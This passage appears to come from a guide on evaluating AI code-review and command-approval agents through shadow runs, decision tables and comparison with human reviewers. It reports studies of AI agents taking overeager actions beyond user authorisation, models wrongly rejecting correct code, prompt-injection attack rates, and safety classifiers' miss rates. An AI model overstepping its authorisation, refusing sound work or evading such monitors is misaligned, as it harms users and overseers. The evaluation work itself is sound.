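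The trial also lasted only a week. Rewind was merging about 40 pull requests a day, so the trial probably covered 200 to 300. That is enough to find a broken connection or a specialist that keeps raising the same false alarm, but a week leaves little time for a fault to surface in production. North himself describes the early figures as directional.

Vercel's first phase was closer to a hidden run. The classifier labelled every pull request, but the label appeared only as an informational check on GitHub, which engineers could still have opened. The team compared the labels with its own assessment of the risk. This tested the classifier better than a comparison with reviewers' approvals would have, because a reviewer can rightly approve a high-risk change.

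Vercel spent about three weeks changing the prompt before it reached the accuracy it wanted. At over 400 pull requests a week, the classifier would have labelled more than 1,200 in that time, but not all with the same prompt. A prompt just corrected to handle last week's mistakes will do well on last week's cases, so the best evidence comes from new pull requests after the last edit. A team should therefore freeze the prompt and run it for a while longer before relying on the result.

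In its second phase, Vercel posted the classifier's label and reasons as a comment on every pull request, with an "Incorrect?" link. The team reviewed each complaint and added the classifier's mistakes to its tests. These complaints probably reveal needless escalations better than false approvals, because authors have a reason to object to a HIGH label they disagree with but may not notice when a risky change is labeled LOW.

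Developers at Ona accepted 88% of the agent's comments, which Stark says led the team to ask whether the agent could approve some changes outright. The acceptance rate is weak evidence that it could, because it doesn't account for problems the agent missed. The team got better evidence by spending two weeks tracking pull requests that reviewers simply approved.

But those reviewers could see the agent's comments. Some may have had nothing to add because the agent had already found the problems, and others may have relied on it without checking. Ona also used the two weeks to work out its six conditions, so this was not a test of the finished rules. Ona could have tested them by running them silently on the next two weeks of pull requests.

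### Staged mode and shadow evaluation at GitHub

GitHub's rollout guide uses "shadow" in yet another sense, for one of its four steps for AI workflows: report only, staged mode, shadow evaluation, and direct changes to the live system.

Staged mode is the closest to what other companies call shadow mode. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the workflow runs and the AI completes its analysis, but the system only previews actions that would change something. A team can stage one type of action and leave others active, for example by letting an agent post comments while it only previews new pull requests. The previews appear in the summary of each run, so a team that wants reviewers to decide independently has to keep them from looking there.

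If a team builds its own type of action, it also has to program that action to check for staged mode. Without the check, the action could take effect during a preview. This is another reason to use read-only credentials in a shadow run.

In shadow evaluation, the agent makes real changes, but in a temporary repository instead of the production one. GitHub recommends staged mode when the main doubt is about the agent's judgement, and shadow evaluation when it is about whether the actions work properly.

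Staged mode would show an approving agent's decision to approve pull request 4127. Shadow evaluation would have the agent submit a real approval in a copy of the repository that nobody uses. The team could then check whether the approval counts toward the required number, whether it lapses when the author adds new code, and whether two simultaneous runs produce two approvals. The team might also discover, before the agent runs in the real repository, that automatic merging is on and that the agent's approval merges the change.

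### What a shadow run can miss

The worst failures are rare and may not occur during the trial. In Meta's data from the early risk score, about 1 change in 600 caused an incident. At that rate, a trial the size of Rewind's would more likely than not contain no such change, and one the size of Vercel's would contain about two, perhaps neither of them in the low-risk class. A week without failures is therefore weak evidence that the agent will avoid rare disasters, and the number of cases a company needs depends on the error rate it wants to rule out.

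A back-test can partly fill this gap because the company can choose the cases. Banks do this when they build credit models, and the FDIC manual says the sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts and 1,000 bad ones, even though most borrowers repay. A software company could include every past change that caused an incident and every one in which a reviewer found a serious fault. It needs both kinds because people let through the changes that caused incidents, so those alone can't show whether the agent would catch what people usually catch. Bad changes would be far more common in this test than in live use, so the share of the agent's approvals that turn out to be wrong in the test wouldn't predict the share in live use.

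Authors also have no reason to adapt to an agent whose verdict has no effect. Once the verdict counts, the incentive that led Ona's engineers to write smaller pull requests could also lead someone to split a 1,500-line change in two to stay under the limit. Attackers also have little to gain from fooling the agent during a trial, so a shadow run with no successful prompt injection is poor evidence of safety. The team has to test the agent with its own attacks.

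Shadow traffic may also be easier on the system than live use. Facebook's dark launch exposed bugs that the engineers fixed before the release, but others appeared later, as the site grew from 70 million to 175 million users. Facebook (2009) reports that the team had treated its load balancers, which distribute connections among servers, as if they had unlimited capacity, but each could handle only so many connections before it began to drop them. Users' browsers then tried to reconnect, which sent a burst of requests to the servers behind the load balancers, and the cycle repeated. Another service ran without trouble for many months, but under heavier use it began to seize up after running normally for several days.

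The load on an approving agent can change as soon as its approvals count. During a shadow run, nobody waits for the agent's answer, so an hour's delay does no harm. Developers also don't respond to its objections by pushing several quick fixes and expecting a new review of each. The number of pull requests may rise too. Ona merged more than three times as many in the four weeks after it switched on approvals as in the four weeks before. To prepare for a higher load, a company can send the agent several times the normal traffic in advance and measure how long it takes to answer.

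The results of a shadow run apply only to the agent and conditions that the company tested. Ona treats a change of AI model as a material change to its approval policy. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning a system to shadow mode if its unsupported actions become more frequent or the data it receives changes. A company that has kept its log and read-only credentials needs little more for a second run than money for the model's fees and a few weeks of human review.

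## Comparing the agent's decisions with those of human reviewers

A shadow run gives a company a log of paired decisions, one by the agent and one by a human reviewer. The agreement rate between them is close to useless on its own. Reviewers approve most pull requests, so an agent that approves everything will agree with them nearly all the time, while a careful agent that escalates whatever it is unsure about will often seem to disagree.

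### Which two decisions to pair

The company should pair the agent's verdict with the first human verdict on the same version of the pull request, given by a reviewer who hadn't seen the agent's verdict.

The agent's decision has to be compared with the reviewer's first verdict, because reviewers approve most pull requests in the end. The online shop's reviewer stopped the first version of the logout change and approved the second. If the shop compared the agent's approval of the first version with the reviewer's final decision, it would record an agreement and miss the agent's mistake. If it did this for every pull request, it would have hardly any human objections to compare with the agent's decisions.

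The company also has to decide beforehand what counts as a human stop. A request for changes clearly counts. A comment probably should count if it led the author to change what the code does, but not if it only suggested a clearer variable name. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule for judging PagerDuty's coding agents, which counts only pull requests that a human approved without asking for revisions. PagerDuty points out that even a clean approval may mean either that the code was excellent or that nobody looked closely.

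Some agents have more than two verdicts. Rewind's agent can approve a pull request, ask the author for changes, or send it to a human reviewer. North stresses that asking for changes is not an escalation, because the author fixes the problem and the agent reviews the pull request again. For a simple comparison, requests for changes and escalations both count as "did not approve", but the log should record them separately.

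Some reviews will produce no usable verdict, perhaps because the agent timed out. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US regulator of medical devices, warns that dropping unclear results will probably bias the measured performance. One option it offers is to calculate the results twice, counting the unclear cases first as positive and then as negative. If the agent's job is to approve cases, a missing verdict should approve nothing and send the case to a person, so the company can simply count it as an escalation. It should also report how many verdicts were missing, because an agent that keeps crashing would otherwise look cautious.

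### The decision table

Suppose a company compares the agent's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,000 pull requests (the figures are invented). The humans approved 940 and stopped 60. The agent approved 400, including 4 that the humans stopped, and escalated the other 600.

| | Human approved | Human stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approved | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| Agent escalated | 544 | 56 | 600 |
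| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The share approved is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. This is how much reviewing the agent could take over.

Humans agreed with 396 of the agent's 400 approvals, or 99%. This rate measures only agreement on approvals, so the agent's overall error rate could be higher than 1%.

The agent would have approved 4 of the 60 changes that humans stopped, a false approval rate of 6.7%. An approval counts as false here if a reviewer objected to the change, but reviewers make mistakes too. The agent would also have escalated 544 of the 940 changes that humans approved, a needless escalation rate of 58%.

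Raw agreement is the share of all cases in which the two decisions match. Both approved 396 cases and neither approved 56, so they agreed on 452 out of 1,000, or 45.2%.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that tries to remove the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the agent and the humans decided independently, each at their usual rate. The agent approves 40% of pull requests and humans approve 94%, so by chance both would approve 0.40 × 0.94 = 37.6% of them and both would decline to approve 0.60 × 0.06 = 3.6%. Adding these gives a *p*ₑ of 41.2%, so kappa is (0.452 − 0.412) / (1 − 0.412), or about 0.07. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

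So an agent that avoided approving 56 of the 60 bad changes barely beats chance on this measure. Raw agreement and kappa give each of the 544 needless escalations the same weight as a false approval, but an escalation isn't a prediction that the human will object. An agent that escalates every database migration may simply be following its rules, and a reviewer who then approves the migration hasn't contradicted it.

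It helps to put the same figures beside those of three other invented agents that review the same 1,000 pull requests:

| Agent | Share approved | Human agreement with its approvals | False approval rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 40% | 99% | 6.7% | 45.2% | 0.07 |
| Approves 400 at random | 40% | 94% | 40% | 41.2% | 0 |
| Approves 900, of which humans stopped 20 | 90% | 97.8% | 33.3% | 92% | 0.46 |
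| Approves everything | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% | 0 |

The agent that approves everything has the highest raw agreement, but its kappa is zero. Kappa also misleads, because it ranks the third agent far above the first even though the third approves one in three bad changes. For much the same reason, the FDA discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone and recommends publishing the whole two-by-two table.

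A company should start with the false approval rate when judging whether the agent is safe enough. The share of changes the agent approves shows whether it would save enough work to be worth running. Agreement on approvals estimates how often a reviewer would have objected to a change the agent approved, but it depends heavily on how many bad changes are submitted. Kappa is better suited to other tasks, such as checking whether two human reviewers apply the same standard.

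The FDA also recommends reporting results as both fractions and percentages. The fraction "4 out of 60" shows how little evidence supports the figure of 6.7%, since one more false approval would have raised it to 8.3%.

The table can also hide how many bad changes the fixed rules stopped. Suppose 45 of the 60 bad changes touched protected files, so the agent could never have approved them. The language model then had only 15 bad changes to catch, and it missed 4 of them, or 27%. This doesn't make the whole system worse, but a company that plans to shorten its list of protected files needs to know the model's miss rate. It should make a separate table for the pull requests the rules allow the agent to approve.

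Splitting the data further quickly leaves few cases in each group. PagerDuty sorts pull requests into ten kinds of work and five levels of impact so that it can compare similar ones. If the 1,000 pull requests were spread evenly across those fifty groups, each group would have 20, and a human would have stopped only about one of them.

### What Rewind's 99% can show

According to North, humans agreed with about 99% of the agent's approvals at Rewind, counting only those that also got a human review. Rewind had required 90% agreement before the agent's approvals could take effect.

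The worked example has the same 99%, and the same 40% share approved, but North doesn't report how many pull requests humans stopped. Without that number nobody can work out the false approval rate, which is

share approved × (1 − agreement on approvals) / share humans stopped.

The rate would be 6.7%, as in the example, if Rewind's reviewers stopped 6% of pull requests, and 20% if they stopped only 2%.

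The 90% gate is weaker than it sounds. In the example, an agent could approve 400 pull requests, 40 of them bad, and still pass. Those 40 would be two thirds of all the bad changes, whereas approving 400 pull requests at random would let through only about 24. A threshold on this measure has to be well above the share of pull requests that humans approve, or it may admit an agent that can't spot problems. Rewind's result was much better than its gate required, and probably better than chance too, unless its reviewers approve nearly everything at the first attempt.

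The 99% figure covers the trial week, when reviewers could see the agent's verdict, and the first week of live approvals. In that second week, pull requests the agent approved no longer needed a human review, so those that still got one weren't a random sample. Engineers may have asked for a colleague's opinion on the changes that worried them, which would make the figure more impressive, or they may have asked colleagues who tend to approve, which would make it less impressive.

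Vercel reports a similar figure, with a similar problem. Engineers requested changes on 0.9% of the pull requests its classifier labelled LOW, but only 43% of those pull requests were reviewed once review became optional. Vercel doesn't say whether the 0.9% is a share of all LOW pull requests or only of the reviewed ones. If it is a share of all of them, reviewers requested changes on about 2% of the ones they read.

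PagerDuty expects this difficulty to grow as more kinds of change merge without a human verdict, so it plans to have people review a sample of them. It also suggests occasionally returning a whole group to full human review and comparing the results. A random sample would let the company keep filling in the top row of its table. The bottom row needs no sampling because every escalated change already gets a human verdict.

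### Judging the disagreements

When the agent and the reviewer disagree, somebody has to find out who was right. For example, when Intercom tested its agent on past pull requests, the agent flagged a one-line text change. This looked like a needless escalation at first, but the agent was right.

A third reviewer can settle most cases, preferably without knowing what the agent or the first reviewer decided. The third reviewer should get the same version of the code and the same description, and write down a verdict and a reason. The company should then reveal the agent's and the first reviewer's reasons, since either may have found something the third reviewer missed. It should keep the third reviewer's original answer as well as any revised one.

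If the third reviewer sees only disagreements, the blinding doesn't work very well, because somebody has objected to or escalated every case. Reviewing only disagreements also distorts the statistics, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the third reviewer judges all 548 disagreements in the example, upholds three of the four human objections, and finds faults in 12 of the 544 changes that the agent escalated and the first reviewer approved. If the company assumes that every agreement was correct, it will count 71 bad changes (3 + 12 + 56), of which the agent approved 3, so the false approval rate will seem to have fallen to 4.2%.

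Suppose the third reviewer also checks a random quarter of the 396 changes that both approved and finds one bad change among those 99, which suggests about four in the full 396. The agent would then have approved about 7 of 75 bad changes, or 9.3%. Judging only the disagreements misses bad changes that both approved, so it can lower the agent's count of false approvals but never raise it.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that the practice gives biased estimates. A third opinion can still be useful if the company reports it separately. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers applied a third test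 to 86 results on which a new test for respiratory infections and an existing one disagreed. The third test matched the new one 55 times and the existing one 31 times. The researchers didn't use the third test to change any results, because it could be wrong too.

Code reviewers have an advantage because they can often run the disputed version and see whether it fails, which is better evidence than a third opinion.

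Disagreements also differ in severity. One of the four false approvals might expose customers' addresses while another misspells a label. The company could grade the harm that would have resulted from merging the version the agent approved, using a scale like the one Anthropic used for sessions its safety systems had flagged. Anthropic scored possible harm from 0, for something reversible on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm across a company. Damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7. A single false approval scored at 8 should probably delay a rollout, even if three scored at 1 would not.

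Severity can also affect what counts as a miss. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2%. They say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because the actions weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but a team that relabels cases after seeing the agent's answers can end up excusing real mistakes. It is safer to have someone who hasn't seen the answers check the labels.

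Once the company has confirmed a mistake, it can save the pull request as a test case, with the correct verdict, the severity and the reason. The test cases should include needless escalations as well as false approvals, because if every case were a bad change, an agent could pass by escalating everything.

At Rewind, engineers react to the agent's comments with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a manager or technical lead spends about half an hour a week reading a digest of the reactions. If that person suppresses a noisy type of finding, the suppression expires after 90 days unless somebody justifies it again. North explains that without this limit, one bad week of reactions could gradually lead the agent to miss a real problem.

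### Tests built around rare dangers

Dangerous cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so the companies that sell command-approval agents use that traffic mainly to measure needless blocks. They test for false approvals on separate collections of dangerous actions.

In March 2026, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That figure doesn't show whether auto mode catches harmful actions, since a classifier that allowed everything would have scored 0%. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. These came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't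 go.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

Anthropic also found that reducing needless blocks made auto mode miss more overeager actions. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anyone who saw only the results on ordinary traffic would have noticed the drop in needless blocks but not the rise in misses.

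OpenAI's tests from April 2026 have a similar design. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had themselves approved, but an agent that approved everything would score 100% on this measure. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test safety because, they say, OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83%, but it was tested on cases from real sessions, so the difference doesn't show that Auto-review was safer.

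Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of these commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. No third reviewer was needed to settle these disagreements, because every command was dangerous by design. But the comparison included no safe commands, so it could not measure needless blocks. The rise from 83% to 89% may not be an improvement, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than one the user might have authorised.

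A second test gives better evidence of progress. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

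Results like these can also depend on the supervised agent as well as the agent that approves its actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt-injection attacks on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without an approving agent, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against Sol without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by about two thirds, which is a better measure of its contribution than the 5.83% rate. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

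An approver that blocks too much can still do well on a test set that contains only dangerous cases. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs every dangerous task with a safe version. In each of the 102 pairs, a user asks a coding agent to run a tool in a software project. The request, the command and the files are the same, except that the tool's code is harmless in one version and deletes or overwrites a protected file in the other. An approver that reads only the command cannot tell the two versions apart, so it will tend to allow both or block both.

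Six existing approval systems let harm through in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and gives a language model a short report of what the command did. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. It let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1% of the safe twins. However, the researchers designed both Caper and the test, and Caper is built to detect the kind of hidden harm that the test contains. On SABER, a benchmark that other researchers built, Caper's lead was smaller but still clear, with harm in 6.7% of tasks against 14.8% to 21.2% for the others.

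The same idea would work for pull requests. The logout change could appear in two codebases, one where staff accounts share the setting and one where they have their own. An agent that approved the change only in the second codebase would show that it checks who uses a setting.

Tests based on past human reviews can't show whether the agent is right when it reports a problem that the human reviewers didn't. OpenAI says that one of its tests for AI code review has this limitation because it contains only problems that humans had already found. A person has to check any new finding, as with unexplained disagreements in the shadow log.

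### Models that reject correct code

Needless escalations can also occur when a language model reports faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to judge whether the code met a written requirement, without running it. In one prompt, Jin and Chen asked only for yes or no; in a second, they also asked for an explanation; and in a third, they asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

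On one set of 164 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the longest. The longest prompt eliminated the model's 4 false approvals, but it also led the model to reject 77 more correct solutions. This prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so writing them can't have influenced the verdict. Merely asking for them seems to have made the model more likely to find fault.

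Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a logic error, often without an example of an input that would make the code fail. Others were based on invented or misread requirements. Complaints about style were rare.

The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of rejecting correct code on the same tasks rose only from 26.2% to 36%. When Jin and Chen asked a small Mistral model for explanations, it rejected slightly less correct code and accepted about twice as much faulty code. These rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for today's approving agents, because all five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current ones, and a self-contained function is much simpler than a pull request. Still, asking an agent to suggest fixes as well as give a verdict may turn approvals into needless objections, so a team that changes its prompt this way should fill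 in a new decision table afterwards.

Jin and Chen also tried a remedy. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix behaved identically or broke something. On the 164 tasks, this cut the average share of correct solutions rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, though slightly more faulty code got through in most cases. The benchmark's tests are close to an answer key, but a real project's tests may not cover the disputed behaviour, just as the shop's login tests didn't cover staff accounts. In that case, a passing test is a poor reason to overrule the agent.

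## How reliable the human reviewers are as a yardstick

A decision table treats the human reviewer's verdict as the right answer. If the reviewers miss faults, an agent scores higher by missing them too than by finding them.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pull requests in the earlier example were actually bad, and that reviewers stopped 60 of them and missed 40. Two agents each approve 4 of the 60. The first also approves all 40 that the reviewers missed, while the second escalates 30 of them and approves 10. Measured against the reviewers' decisions, both agents have a false approval rate of 4 out of 60, and the second looks worse because its 30 extra catches count as needless escalations. But the first approved 44 of the 100 bad pull requests, and the second approved 14.

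An agent could easily share its reviewers' blind spots, since both read the same edited lines and the same reassuring description.

### Careful reviewers also disagree

Even experts who take their time often reject what other experts accepted. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, mixed in with many AI-written ones. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change, and they accepted only about 68% of the 47.

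The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and some of the issues were old. They also rated the 47 changes as about 90% ready to merge on average, so many of their objections were probably about style or finish. Still, an agent that would have stopped a third of a team's merged changes may disagree with the original reviewers no more than another expert would.

### How reviewers change with experience

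Reviewers' standards can also drift during a trial. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people become less careful as they review more agent-written code. They used pull requests that coding agents such as Copilot and Devin had submitted to popular GitHub projects over about seven months of 2025. For each of the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these, they compared the earlier half of the person's reviews with the later half, covering 11,429 reviews in total.

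The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Both figures are low because many reviews contain only comments. The researchers also divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The comparison of halves is more reliable because both halves contain the same people, while the reviews in the last of the ten groups may come mainly from the busiest reviewers.

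Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most tended to cut their comments the most, which Yu and colleagues interpret as declining effort. But some of this would happen even if reviewers stayed just as careful, because they usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they object to.

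To check whether reviewers had simply become more lenient with everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, 37.8% of these reviews were approvals, compared with 30.7% for agent-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. The gap was wider in July, but that month's data included only 207 reviews of human-written code. These results are evidence against reviewers having become more lenient overall. However, the comparison doesn't follow individual reviewers or explain why they became stricter with human authors.

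Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't show that anyone approved worse code. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and reviewers may have approved more because the code was better. The researchers point out that the pull requests didn't get smaller, and that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The increase was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller and compatible with no change, although people who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts.

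Drift is a problem for a shadow run, whatever causes it. If reviewers approve a little more each month, an unchanged agent will seem to make fewer and fewer false approvals. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone re-check long streaks of approvals by the same person.

More recent data show that reviewers are commenting less while reviewing more code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed merged pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from organisations that develop AI. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that got a human review stayed near 80% from early 2024 to June 2026, but reviewers' comments on the reviewed changes fell from about 4 to 1.8 per thousand lines. For changes with traces of AI use, the rate in June 2026 was 1.4.

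Longer changes explain much of this fall. The published counts for changes without detectable AI use imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1. The researchers didn't exclude generated files, so some of the extra lines may be ones nobody needed to read. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to investigate, not as proof that reviewers have stopped understanding the code.

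Among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, they found that the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from about half in early 2024 to about a fifth in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the share was still around 40%, so part of the drop came from repositories that joined the sample later.

It can also be hard to tell from the records whether a human reviewed a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. In projects with both human and agent authors, the paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. However, about a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as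 to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. If a company counts these instructions as reviews, its decision table will include verdicts that no reviewer gave.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment stopped 143 of the planted dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

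Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't harm their own projects, and people protecting their own code might be more careful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

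People did far better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group saw permission prompts for 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should do. They stopped 142 of them, or about 60%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the actions were different and because each participant here faced seven such actions, and someone who has already caught one may look harder for the next. A company can't assume that its own reviewers would catch either 13.6% or 60%.

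Reviewers' answers also depend on the kind of question. Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so someone who has stopped reading individual prompts may still be supervising the work.

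Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired or lack expertise. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users approved, and in some of those cases the users may therefore have been wrong rather than Auto-review.

Human verdicts also depend on how many decisions people have to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a hypothetical system that escalates five actions a day to a person with one that escalates 500. In its model, escalating more can make the system less safe, because a tired reviewer approves the malicious action along with hundreds of harmless ones. The paper has no experiment with human reviewers, but if its assumption about fatigue is right, a shadow run can understate how well people would review later, because during the run they still handle every case rather than only those the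 agent escalates.

### Was human review already empty?

Before its rollout, Vercel found that engineers had approved over half of pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. It concluded that mandatory review was already "theater". One incident during the rollout fits this view. The classifier labelled a change to the site's redirects HIGH, and a human reviewed and approved it, but the change caused the incident and forced a rollback.

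A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write, and five minutes is enough to review a small change such as a new button colour. Vercel's later figures support this view. When review became optional for low-risk changes, engineers still reviewed 43% of them, and 70% of those reviews had no comments. Some engineers may have reviewed out of habit, but those who saw review as only a formality could have skipped it.

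*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) gives mixed evidence on how reliable human reviewers are. ("LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", a common way to approve a change.) In five large software projects, 64.7% of the pull requests studied had reviews without comments. Examining reviews by hand, the researchers judged these silent reviews superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments. Code authors also made more edits after a silent approval. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how often the related issues had to be reopened. Silent reviews may do little harm, or reviewers may stay silent mostly on easy changes, where a superficial review is less likely to matter.

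A company can look for better evidence of careful review than comments. Meta (2022) tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, to make sure that its efforts to speed up review didn't encourage people to approve without reading. This measure can overstate attention, because a change may be open on a screen while the reviewer is away, but someone who approves a 300-line change after four seconds is unlikely to have read it carefully.

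Review may also have benefits that don't depend on catching faults. Developers often expect it to spread knowledge of the code, so that more than one person can repair a service when it fails, but it's less clear how much it does so. According to *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (2024), many studies report this expectation, but only three earlier ones had tried to measure how far knowledge spreads. The Spotify researchers traced links that developers deliberately made to other information, so their method can't detect what someone learns by reading without making a link.

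Authors may also take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability to their peers as something like a social contract. With a language-model reviewer, they felt accountable mainly to their own standards. The engineers' accounts don't show that their code gets worse with a language-model reviewer. But if human review does make authors more careful, a shadow run can't reveal how much of that care a company would lose by replacing human reviewers, because authors still expect a human to read everything.

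Vercel's counts show that many reviews led to no visible discussion, which is a good reason to ask whether all of them are necessary. They don't show how many faults the silent reviewers would have caught. If those reviewers approved changes without really checking them, an agent's agreement with them would be no evidence that the agent is safe.

### Better yardsticks

A company can have experts review a random sample of changes again, with more time and without knowing who approved them the first time. METR's test is a useful model. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and asked them to say whether each rejection was for a functional fault, damage to other code or poor code quality.

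The sample should include changes that humans approved as well as changes the agent approved. If experts reject 30% of the agent's approvals and 32% of comparable human approvals, the agent is doing about as well as the humans on this measure. METR makes a similar adjustment when it divides the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by the 68% rate for human-written ones. Counting functional faults separately would be sensible, since an agent could match the humans overall by approving tidier code with more dangerous bugs.

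Bodkin and colleagues propose random audits to test whether the people responsible for AI research understand their own work, but their arithmetic also applies to expert re-review. If 10% of cases are bad, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one. At 5% it takes 45 checks, and by the same formula it takes 230 at 1%. Expert re-review can therefore expose a widespread problem with few checks, but it needs many more to find a rare one.

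To measure how often reviewers catch rare faults, a company can plant some. It might take a real pull request, add a known error such as a missing permission check, and put it in the ordinary review queue with merging blocked. It would then give the agent the same version and compare how often the agent and the reviewers catch the fault. As with the agent's own tests, the queue should also contain harmless versions. The planted faults need to resemble the ones people make, because obvious errors would make a reviewer or agent seem better at finding faults than they are. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when, and knowing this may make them more careful than usual.

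The catch rate also affects how much to delegate. In the earlier invented example, which assumed a perfect reviewer, approval without a human was justified only when the chance of a problem was below 1 in 120. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of bad changes, that limit would rise to about 1 in 16. It would rise because the human review was worth less, even though the changes were no safer, so the company should consider improving that review before concluding that the agent can take over.

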